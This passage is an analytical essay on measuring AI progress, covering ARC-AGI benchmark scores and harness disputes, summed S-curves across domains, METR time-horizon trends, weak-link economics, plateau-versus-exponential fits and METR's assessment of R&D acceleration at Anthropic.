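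General-purpose models now come close to the maximum score on both tests. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) reported that the best verified commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2. A system built on Gemini 3 Pro that improved its answers over repeated attempts scored 54%, at about fourteen times the cost per puzzle. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

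Scores also rose quickly in the annual contest, whose winning entries can all run offline. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% to 91% in a year. The method, at least, carried over quickly from one set of grid puzzles to the next.

### The 97.1% and the 0%

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the goal by trial and error. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people solved all 135 games without preparation. When the test appeared in March 2026, the best of the leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%.

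The scoring makes low numbers likely. If a person needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the model needs $a$, the model's score for that level is

$$\min\left(1,\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right).$$

A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. That person is the second-best of ten first-time players, so most people would score below 100% too. The scale also exaggerates late progress, since a model that already finishes every level could go from 25% to 100% by halving its actions. The scoring formula wasn't the main reason for the low scores in 2026, because even after Opus 5's results in July, models had solved only six of the 25 public games.

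One check with Duke University tested whether the models simply couldn't see the games or enter their moves properly. Claude Opus 4.6, playing with a hand-built harness (also called a scaffold), scored 97.1% on a game the harness was designed for and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The high score shows that the model could perceive a game and act in it, while the zero suggests that the winning strategy came from the people who wrote the harness. This is an example of Chollet's point about prior knowledge, although a single pair of games can't show how often it happens.

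For this reason, ARC Prize's official scores exclude harnesses built for the test. Chollet argues that ordinary people need no task-specific help with these games, so a general AI shouldn't need it either.

### The dispute over the later scores

Scores stayed tiny for a few months. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a newsletter post, gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Then they rose quickly:

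| 2026 | Model | Official or standard harness | With the provider's own memory settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

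The last column began with OpenAI's complaint that GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every action in the official test. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that OpenAI turned on two settings, one that keeps the reasoning and another that summarises old material when the record gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. With the new settings, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels. The rise from 7.8% to 38.3% is nearly fivefold, not the tripling in the title, so those two figures may come from different sets of games.

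Chollet accepted the objection in part. He said that harnesses should not contain knowledge of the benchmark, but that general settings available to every customer are fair if the settings and the cost are public. By September, ARC Prize was publishing scores for GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward the notes a model saves, and the other also preserves the model's reasoning.

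With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the other harness, it scored at least 98% at both settings. The model therefore lost points on the standard harness mostly because it forgot its reasoning between moves, not because it couldn't work out the games. People don't forget their reasoning after every move, so the higher score is arguably the better one to compare with people's scores. The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies.

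Neither version contains a strategy for a particular game, unlike the harness that scored 97.1% and then 0%, so hand-built tricks for a known game can't explain results near 100%. Memorised solutions are also an unlikely explanation, because the scores come from games that ARC Prize hasn't made public.

Training on similar games is still a possible explanation. The Decoder points out that Opus 5 was the first model in the table whose developer could have seen the format of ARC-AGI-3 during development. Anthropic could have collected worked examples from comparable puzzles and rewarded the model for exploring and planning well in them. ARC Prize instead credits better logical reasoning, and notes that Opus 5 translated games into algebra, which its researchers hadn't seen a model do before. Both explanations could be true, since the model might have learned to reason that way by training on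 puzzle games.

Guanghan Ning's Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzle games, partly tests whether skill carries over. Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and its score of 43.4 was statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on data from the genre, but the test can't show what data Anthropic used. If he is right, some skill carried over to new games of a familiar kind, but much less carried over to unfamiliar combinations of rules.

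Part of the dispute comes from what ARC-AGI-3 leaves out. Chollet's idea of efficiency covers both the practice a system needs within a new task and the experience it already has. The score counts actions within the game but not the number of similar games the model played in training. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, which is strong evidence that it now learns a game quickly once it starts playing. Only its developer has the data to tell whether it did so with anything like a person's prior experience.

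### Why new tests start with low scores

Test designers want to measure what current models can't do, so they choose tasks those models fail. Suppose they draft 100 kinds of puzzle and the leading models already solve 80 of them. If they publish only the other 20, the first scores will be close to zero, even though skill from older tests carried over to 80 of the 100 new puzzles. A low first score is evidence of a real gap on the published tasks, but it is poor evidence of how models do on new tasks in general.

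Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks attract more interest when top models score badly on them, which would add to the effect. Tasks that models fail for incidental reasons can also get through the filter, as GPT-5.6 Sol's lost reasoning shows, and those failures disappear once somebody fixes the set-up.

A test's launch score can understate how well skill transfers to new tests, but later gains can overstate it. A famous test with a low best score gives developers a clear target, so scores on it may rise faster than scores on equally new but little-known tasks. The gap between Opus 5's gains on ARC-AGI-3 and on Witness is what one would expect if this had happened.

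Changes to the questions also make scores harder to compare. Artificial Analysis included Humanity's Last Exam on its leaderboard in July 2026 but used HLE-Diamond in its October index, so the two sets of scores shouldn't be plotted on the same curve. FrontierMath was corrected in June 2026, so scores from before and after the correction aren't comparable either.

Tests in the same series can rank models differently. Alberto reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 both scored over 90% on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but Opus 5's official score on ARC-AGI-3 was almost four times GPT-5.6 Sol's. Much of that difference came from the set-up, but nobody could have predicted from scores on the first two tests how much the set-up would matter on the third.

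The ARC Prize Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. Low first scores would be unsurprising, because the foundation is designing the test around what models still can't do. Better evidence of whether skill carries over would come from testing older and newer models, all finished before the format became public. If the newer models scored much higher, their improvement on earlier tests would have carried over to a task nobody had trained them for.

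## Whether adding new domains keeps total progress going

AI can keep advancing even if skill in one domain never carries over to another. When scores in one domain level off, developers can train a system for a different one. Optimists expect this to keep overall progress going, and a simple sum shows when it would.

### Ten curves added together

Suppose there are ten domains, each scored from 0 to 100. Domain $i$ follows the usual S-curve and reaches 50 points in year $i$, so the midpoints are a year apart. The total in year $t$ is

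$$T(t)=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{100}{1+e^{-2(t-i)}}.$$

The 2 in the exponent means that a domain takes two years to go from 12 points to 88.

| Year | Total | Gain over the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 50 |
| 3 | 250 | 98 |
| 5 | 450 | 100 |
| 7 | 650 | 100 |
| 9 | 848 | 98 |
| 10 | 936 | 88 |
| 11 | 986 | 50 |
| 12 | 998 | 12 |

For most of this period, the total rises by about 100 points a year, although most domains hardly change in any given year. Between years 5 and 6, for example, domains 5 and 6 gain 38 points each, and the other eight gain 24 points combined.

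The total levels off at 1,000 because there is no eleventh domain. Twenty domains would postpone the plateau by ten years. In year 8, the totals for ten domains and for twenty differ by less than a point, so nobody could tell from the total alone that the supply of new domains was about to run out.

While the supply of new domains lasts, average yearly growth is the size of a domain divided by the number of years between domains. If a new 100-point domain came every three years, growth would average about 33 points a year. Even with an endless supply, the total can level off. If the first domain adds 100 points, the second 50, the third 25 and so on, the total never passes 200. If a new domain comes every year and each is twice as large as the one before, the total roughly doubles every year until the domains run out.

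A domain's size depends on what people value. The example gives every domain 100 points, which would make spelling worth as much as drug design.

### Steps and waits in real technologies

Richard Foster, a management consultant, popularised the S-curve in his 1986 book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage*. He plotted a technology's performance against the effort firms had put into it. Early effort achieves little, then performance climbs quickly and finally nears a limit. At that point, a rival has the chance to overtake with a newer technology. If Foster had plotted performance against time instead, the curve would also flatten when firms stopped investing.

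Kurzweil argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that a method such as shrinking the transistors on a chip gives exponential growth until it exhausts its potential, and that a fundamentally different method then takes over. In Edge's *One Half an Argument* he called this pattern a "cascade of S-curves". Each curve is a different way of increasing the same quantity, the amount of computing that a given sum of money buys. This kind of growth needs no new domains, but it does need a quantity with no nearby maximum, unlike an exam percentage, which cannot exceed 100.

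Marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested the idea in 2005 on 14 technologies from four markets. The data did not fit a single S-curve. Performance stood still for long periods and then jumped, and the curves of rival technologies might cross several times or never.

Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, extended the work to 25 technologies in six markets. They compared a model in which progress comes in irregular steps separated by waits with eight alternatives, including exponential growth and several S-curves. The step-and-wait model gave better predictions than the traditional methods. Moore's law did not hold for every technology, even within a single market.

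If progress in a domain comes in steps, a flat stretch may only be a pause before the next step, as it was for hard protein targets before AlphaFold. The total over many domains can still rise fairly smoothly if the steps come at different times. But Sood and colleagues also found that steps got smaller and waits longer as more technologies competed in a market. They had proposed a theory that would explain this, in which rivals divide a limited supply of money and researchers. The same could happen to a field that adds domains faster than it adds people, although separate domains don't compete for customers as rival technologies do.

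### Why progress in one domain might help the next

The case for breadth is that one method can serve many fields, which can then share the cost of developing it. DeepMind, for example, extended AlphaZero from Go to chess and shogi. Suppose a specialised system costs 10 units, while a general model costs 50 plus 2 for each domain it is adapted to. Covering ten domains costs 100 units with specialised systems and 70 with the general model. An eleventh domain adds 10 units with a specialised system but only 2 with the general model, so developers can afford to enter domains that would not justify their own system.

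Tools made in one field can also speed up progress in another. Sood and colleagues give the example of high-speed steel, which improved cutting tools and so led engineers to develop sturdier machines to drive them. Magnetic storage likewise benefited from advances in semiconductors and fibre optics. Similarly, according to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), AI agents now produce 3D content by writing programs for modelling software and game engines, so their programming skill is useful beyond programming itself.

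Eric Drexler took this view furthest in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He described general capability as a large collection of specialised AI services, including some that develop new services, so no single system has to be good at everything. In his account, general capability grows as long as the collection can add useful services, and it grows faster if machines do more of the development.

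US economic history offers some evidence that continued progress depends on automating new tasks. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimated how productivity would have grown if no more tasks had passed from people to machines after 1950, while the machines already in use kept improving at their historical rates. Productivity growth in the private business sector between 1950 and 2023 would have been 87% lower.

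The estimate is rough. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks industries had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic". They warn that the numbers in their draft may change.

Their model also shows why adding a domain isn't enough by itself to keep total progress going. A firm switches from people to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch brings no gain at first. The gain comes later, because machines improve at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. If a machine stopped improving on the day it took over a task, the economy would get almost nothing from the switch.

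### Growth rates in different domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) provides the most direct evidence on whether domains improve together. METR took nine existing benchmarks with public scores and some estimate of how long the tasks take people, then worked out which time horizon would produce each model's score. It handled data on Tesla's self-driving software separately and ran almost no new experiments.

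| Domain | Tests | 50% time horizon, early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, maths contests, science questions | METR's own tasks, LiveCodeBench, AIME, GPQA and others | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or browser | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving | Tesla data | not comparable | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Video-MME, CG-Bench | no meaningful value | none |

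Computer use was far behind the leading group but improving about as fast. The fiftyfold gap equals between five and six doublings, or about two years at four months per doubling. METR mentions poor tools as a possible reason for the gap, since OSWorld's designers had traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. But agents also did badly on WebArena, which lets them read a web page's underlying code. Epoch AI's *Where Is My Ten Minute AGI* notes that the median OSWorld task took people only about 112 seconds. People succeeded at about 73% of the tasks, and the best systems of the time at a little over 40%.

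Differences in growth rate eventually matter more than differences in level. Over five years, a horizon that doubles every four months grows by a factor of about 33,000, while one that doubles every 20 months grows by a factor of 8. A domain that starts a hundred times behind the leaders and doubles every four months reaches their present level in a little over two years, though it will still be a hundred times behind if they grow equally fast. If it doubles every 20 months, it needs about 11 years to reach that level, and leaders that double every four months keep getting further ahead.

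In the video tests, length had little to do with difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes long and 67% on videos of half an hour to an hour. If that trend continued, its accuracy wouldn't fall to 50% until videos were more than 1,000 minutes long, or about 17 hours. The model couldn't do 17 hours of human work. The projected length is so high because a question about a long video doesn't take many more steps to answer than a question about a short one.

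METR's comparison found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, which is its best evidence for the optimists. But many of the estimates are fragile. Where a leaderboard gave only an overall percentage, METR assumed that each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, as it does on METR's own tasks. If a model solves 12% of a set of two-minute tasks, that assumption puts its horizon at 12 seconds, whereas a factor of 3.3 would put it at 38 seconds.

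METR could also use only existing benchmarks, which barely test the main skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. METR suspects that benchmark designers may choose domains where they expect progress soon, which would make growth look faster than it is across all work. It had very little data on domains with short horizons, so it could not say whether such domains usually catch up or stagnate.

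Later work updates only parts of the comparison. METR still reports similar exponential trends across domains, though at very different levels, and *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, from November 2026, still relies on the 2025 figures for computer use. In cybersecurity, the summary *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that time horizons have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 had horizons of just over three hours. Rerunning GPT-5.3 Codex's failed tasks with a much larger token budget raised its horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5, a gain equal to ten months of progress at the recent rate. That comparison favors the larger budget because only the failed tasks got a second attempt.

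*Think Fast* (2026) covers a broader set of domains but measures models that answer without writing out their reasoning. The models' horizons doubled every 373 days, about half the pace that METR found for agents with full use of reasoning and tools. The two trends stayed close up to GPT-4 and then separated. Written reasoning or the wider mix of domains could explain the difference. Growth rates seemed to vary between domains within the study, but the figures for single domains were noisy.

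### Domains that are easy to check

Sceptics reply that the domains on these charts share traits that make progress easier. METR notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on with reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts and training reinforces the ones that score well. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* attributes the success of digital agents to four conditions that software happens to satisfy, and finds that other domains satisfy them to different degrees. Domains differ, for example, in how results can be verified.

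The time needed to check each attempt can determine whether such training is practical. Suppose a model needs a million scored attempts. If a program can check each one in 10 seconds, a thousand computers can finish in under three hours. If each attempt requires a week-long laboratory experiment, a thousand laboratories would take about 19 years.

Developers have reason to enter the domains that are quick to check first. In the sum of S-curves, suppose the first six domains come a year apart and the other four, which are harder to check, come three years apart. Growth falls from about 100 points a year to an average of 33 after year 6. It slows because each new domain takes longer to prepare, even though the training method is as good as ever and 400 points are still available.

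Some domains already have a large stock of known answers, so developers don't have to wait for new ones to be collected. AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures from a public archive of measured ones, but that archive holds far fewer RNA structures, and predictions for RNA hardly improved. Agents also still do worse than people on METR's newer tasks that call for judgement and that no program can mark.

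Driving is one domain whose difficulties emerge slowly. *The AI Progress Paradox*, written in 2023, explains why developers had to solve its problems roughly in order. A car that can't stay in its lane can't go on the road and encounter windblown rubbish, and a car that stops for rubbish never covers enough distance to encounter fire engines. Nobody had predicted that pranksters would disable driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Extra computing power doesn't help much with problems that developers haven't encountered yet, which may be one reason Tesla's system improved so much more slowly than the others in METR's comparison.

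*The AI Progress Paradox* also points out that a new employee could have done the tasks AI had mastered by then in the first five minutes on the job, without any background, and that none of them needed long, repeated revision. Agents have since overcome much of the limit on revision in software, where some now complete tasks that take people days. More of the limit on background remains, since METR still compares its time horizons with the work of a new employee.

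### Wider use of the same ability

The number of domains can also rise because people find more uses for a model that isn't getting better. Suppose hospitals, courts and insurers all start using a model over two years to summarise documents, which it could already do accurately. The model is now used in three more domains, but it summarises no better than before. Economists call this spread diffusion. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar distinction in *AI as Normal Technology* between advances in AI methods, the applications that people build on them, and the slow adoption of those applications.

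Evaluators could test whether ability has grown or only its use has spread by giving an old model the same tools and instructions as the new one. If the old model does as well in the new domain, the ability was already there. If the new model does much better, its ability has grown. This check is simple while the old model is available, but past scores are a poor substitute because scores from different years usually come from different set-ups.

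Diffusion can still lead to growth in ability later, because use brings in money and gives developers data and examples of failure to train on. In Drexler's picture, diffusion and growth in ability are almost the same thing, since developing a new service adds to the general capability of the whole collection of services even if the underlying models stay the same. People who use "general capability" to mean a single system's ability to learn would not count this as growth. Much of the disagreement about breadth therefore comes from different definitions, and a chart of domains cannot resolve that part.

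### When the weakest task limits the rest

Adding up scores assumes that strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another. That works when people use the skills separately, as with translation and chess, but many jobs need several skills at once. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) describes economist Charles Jones's example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was lost in 1986 after a rubber seal called an O-ring failed. The other parts, however good, couldn't make up for the failed seal. Economists use the term "weak links" for tasks that limit the whole job in this way.

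Jones and Tonetti build their model of the economy on this idea. With $n$ equally important tasks, where $Y_i$ is the output of task $i$, their formula gives a combined output of

$$Y=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}.$$

The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If $\sigma$ is very large, $Y$ is close to the plain mean. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, the inner exponent is −1 and $Y$ is the harmonic mean, which is $n$ divided by the sum of the reciprocals $1/Y_i$. As $\sigma$ approaches 0, $Y$ approaches the output of the weakest task.

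| Output of the two tasks | Plain mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 2.0 and 0.2 (stronger task doubled) | 1.10 | 0.36 |
| 1.0 and 0.4 (weaker task doubled) | 0.70 | 0.57 |

Doubling the stronger task almost doubles the plain mean but barely changes the harmonic mean. Even an infinite amount of the stronger task would raise the harmonic mean only to 0.4. Adding a third task at 0.1 increases the sum from 1.2 to 1.3 but lowers the harmonic mean from 0.33 to 0.19. Jones and Tonetti make the same point about their model, in which new tasks can easily reduce output when tasks complement one another. They therefore keep the list of tasks fixed and treat inventions as new ways of doing old tasks, as when farmers went from tilling by hand to using an ox and then a tractor.

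The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact value of $\sigma$, as long as it is well below 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses 0.61 (range 0 to 0.83). Those values give a combined output of 0.37 (range 0.20 to 0.42) for tasks at 1.0 and 0.2.

The ten S-curves also look very different to someone who needs all ten skills for one job:

| Year | Plain mean of the ten scores | Harmonic mean |
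|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 65 | 2 |
| 8 | 75 | 14 |
| 9 | 85 | 54 |
| 10 | 94 | 90 |

The harmonic mean stays close to zero through seven years of steady progress, then rises by 40 points in a single year. These figures assume that the system works alone. In the real economy, people do the tasks that machines can't, so output starts from what people can already produce, and its growth is limited by how fast people improve at those tasks.

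The history of computing fits this picture. Jones observes that an ordinary desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet its owner isn't 100 million times as productive. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) explains that computers invert matrices quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. With $\sigma$ at 0.5, the formula implies that if software makes up 2% of the value of everything an economy produces, unlimited free software would make the economy only about 2% richer.

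That calculation holds the other 98% fixed, which optimists dispute. Software that could take over management or laboratory work would change the output of those tasks too. Jones and Tonetti allow for this by letting machines gradually take over tasks, including finding new ideas. In their model, more automation produces more ideas, which lead to more automation, so growth speeds up for at least 50 years.

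Even so, the acceleration is slow. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, income in the model becomes infinite, but not until around 2060, when machines take over people's last tasks.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI company executives to this view of bottlenecks. In Jones's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. In the blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, because machines will take over tasks earlier than Jones allows.

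In these models, therefore, how quickly machines take over the last few tasks matters more than how far ahead they are in the first. METR likewise expects the date when AI automates research, or the whole economy, to depend on the skills AI masters last, but its 2025 comparison had almost no data on how fast those skills were improving.

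## How a real slowdown in general capability would show

An exam score flattens because its scale ends at 100%. A measure with no maximum, such as the time horizon, can also flatten if ability itself is approaching a limit. This slowdown would be hard to see at first, because growth towards a distant limit looks almost the same as growth without one.

### Telling an S-curve from an exponential

Suppose one quantity grows exponentially from 1, reaching $E=e^{rt}$ at time $t$. Another also starts at 1 and grows at almost the same rate, but has a ceiling $K$. When the first has reached $E$, the second is at

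$$L=\frac{KE}{K-1+E}.$$

| Exponential | S-curve with ceiling 100 | S-curve with ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 50 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 500 |

When the exponential reaches 10, the curve with a ceiling of 100 is 8% below it, and the other curve is less than 1% below. The exponential doesn't reach twice a curve's value until that curve is halfway to its ceiling.

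Real measurements are far less precise than that. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, so even a twofold gap would have fallen inside it. Averaging over several models reduces the random error, but not the shared errors that come from testing them all on the same tasks.

The growth rate shows a slowdown slightly earlier. On the S-curve it is $r(1-L/K)$, which falls steadily as the curve rises. If a horizon doubles every 4 months at first, the doubling time is 4.4 months when the horizon is at 9% of its ceiling and 8 months when it is at half. But METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 changed by a fifth when METR revised its tasks in January 2026, so a 10% rise from 4 months to 4.4 would be weak evidence of a slowdown.

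Any data that fit an exponential also fit an S-curve with a high enough ceiling. Measurements can therefore rule out a low ceiling, but they can't show that no ceiling exists.

Growth can also slow down without levelling off. In METR's original trend, the time horizon doubled every seven months, and recent estimates put the doubling time close to four. If growth returned to the old rate, the horizon after a year would be 3.3 times as long instead of 8 times. The two differ by a factor of 2.4, about the same as the ratio between Opus 4.6's estimate of 12 hours and the lower end of its uncertainty interval. One model measured with that much uncertainty couldn't show which rate held, even after a year.

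One reason to expect such a return is that much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, which developers scaled up from a small base. Multiplying the amount spent on it by ten adds only 9% to the total training budget if it starts at 1% of that budget, but makes the total 5.5 times as large if it starts at half. The gains from the early part of that expansion would then become harder to repeat, even though the method still worked.

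### A plateau fitted to METR's data

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's results fit a plateau as well as they fit an exponential. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Its inflection point, where the yearly gain in minutes starts to shrink, fell on 6 June 2025.

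METR considered an S-curve in an appendix to its original study. According to Ge and colleagues, METR put the inflection point far in the future and ruled out a plateau soon for that reason. METR's main evidence was that the logarithms of the horizons lie close to a straight line, with an $R^2$ of 0.98.

METR fitted its line by minimising errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve by minimising errors in minutes. Suppose a curve predicts 80 minutes for a model whose horizon is 100, and 2 minutes for a model whose horizon is 1. When the errors are squared, the first counts 400 times as much as the second in minutes, but only about a tenth as much in logarithms. The S-curve therefore depends mostly on the last few models, while METR's line depends on all of them.

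Ge and colleagues found a mean squared error of 27 for their S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because only their curve was fitted to minimise that error. They also had too few models to hold any back for testing.

Their second model splits the horizon $h$ into a base ability and a reasoning ability:

$$h=\gamma_1\, b(t)\,\bigl(1+\gamma_2\, r(t)\bigr).$$

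Here $b$ and $r$ are S-curves over time, $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are constants, and $r$ applies only to models trained to reason step by step. In the fit, base ability reaches its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning reaches its own in June 2026. On this account, the gains from larger models and more data had largely run out, and reasoning kept the total rising.

Because the two abilities multiply, growth in one can make up for a standstill in the other. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves rises roughly exponentially until the last one levels off. In that simplified version, percentage growth can only fall, since each component adds less as it nears its limit. METR found that percentage growth rose after 2024. The fitted model can match this rise because it includes reasoning only from late 2024, when the first AI models trained for it appeared.

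Continued progress then depends on another advance as large as reasoning. Ge and colleagues say that whether one will come can't be determined from the data. They consider both the plateau and continued exponential growth plausible.

Results since then have gone against the simple S-curve, which reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted inflection date with a measured horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the curve's ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours, or about seven hours on METR's revised tasks. Opus 4.6 was measured at 12 hours in the month the paper appeared. The wide interval around that estimate left some doubt, but a press report on the November update by Kinniment and colleagues put the best models at about a working week.

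The second model is harder to reject because its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's revised figure gives a horizon of roughly 11 hours for that month. A horizon of a working week is well above both forecasts, even if the human times for the longest tasks are wrong by a factor of two.

OpenAI's published log-perplexity figures give some support to the idea of separate components. Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts text before any later training. A model that gives the correct next piece of text an average probability (a geometric mean) of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the figures changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, then improved a lot from GPT-5.3 onwards.

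That fits a base ability that had levelled off, but only temporarily. A single S-curve can't start rising again after it flattens, so forecasters would have to add another each time a component starts improving again. The series is also uncertain. According to thezvi, Toby Ord suspects its shape is a measurement artefact, OpenAI admits it had little text to test on, and a change in how models divide text into pieces may have affected the early values.

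A more basic objection applies to both forecasts. *The latest AI scaling graph*, by Marcus and Ernest Davis (2025), argues that the vertical axis of METR's chart is arbitrary. GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes on METR's tasks, but Marcus and Davis suspect that it would also succeed half the time on some set of tasks averaging 30 seconds, and on another averaging 20 minutes. The time people need to count the words in a passage, for example, depends mostly on its length. If the axis can't support METR's forecast, it can't support a forecast of a plateau either. The objection is weaker against the direction of the trend, because newer models solve tasks in the same set that older ones failed.

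### Earlier claims of a wall

In late 2024, many people thought AI progress was stalling, because larger models trained on more text seemed to bring smaller gains. OpenAI's perplexity figures suggest that gains from that method were indeed shrinking, at least at OpenAI. But OpenAI had already released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. In December it announced o3 and said the model solved 25% of FrontierMath's problems, up from about 2% for the best earlier models.

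Most users had little reason to notice that models were improving greatly at hard mathematics, science and programming, because the models were getting only slightly better at everyday tasks. To these users, progress seemed to have stalled, partly because models could already do many of those tasks.

People again claimed that AI progress was slowing when GPT-5 disappointed them in August 2025. Six months later, Opus 4.6 had a time horizon more than three times GPT-5's on METR's revised tasks. OpenAI's version of the ECI has since risen slightly faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI reports, so GPT-5 did not mark the start of a slowdown.

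Two failed predictions are only weak evidence that a third will fail. In late 2024 a new method arrived in time to keep the trend going, but as Ge and colleagues point out, the next one is not guaranteed to arrive in time.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI companies can see whether progress is slowing before the public can, because they have unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside look at such evidence from inside a company. METR's staff spent 11 weeks on it, using internal benchmark scores, data on computing power, surveys and about 15 interviews.

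The main estimate still comes from benchmarks. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The data include three models that Anthropic finished between July and October 2026 but had not released.

The interval covers only part of the uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. *The Real World vs the Graphs* (Naam) attributes much of Anthropic's public acceleration to catching up with its rivals. Catching up makes a company's models improve faster than before without speeding up improvement in the world's best model.

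The shape of the curve is also uncertain. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) refitted the published points as a jump at Claude Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, which matched the data quite well. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and may be versions of the same underlying model, so the chart may have fewer independent points than it appears to. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd offers one possible reason for a jump. He infers from Mythos's price that it is about five times as large as its predecessor, an increase that Anthropic couldn't keep repeating at the same pace.

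METR said it was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed most of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, and Lorica reports that METR tentatively put that share at 80%. Outsiders can't check the reasoning. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check but says the details are commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to speed up.

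*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani) reports two caveats from METR. The acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks that a program or a model can grade, and Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gains look larger. Neither these caveats nor the lowest estimate of 1.1 would make the finding a slowdown on the tasks METR measured.

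METR also looked for causes of a future slowdown and saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would significantly hold back progress in the next 12 months (extracts in thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). It was not confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more information came in.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

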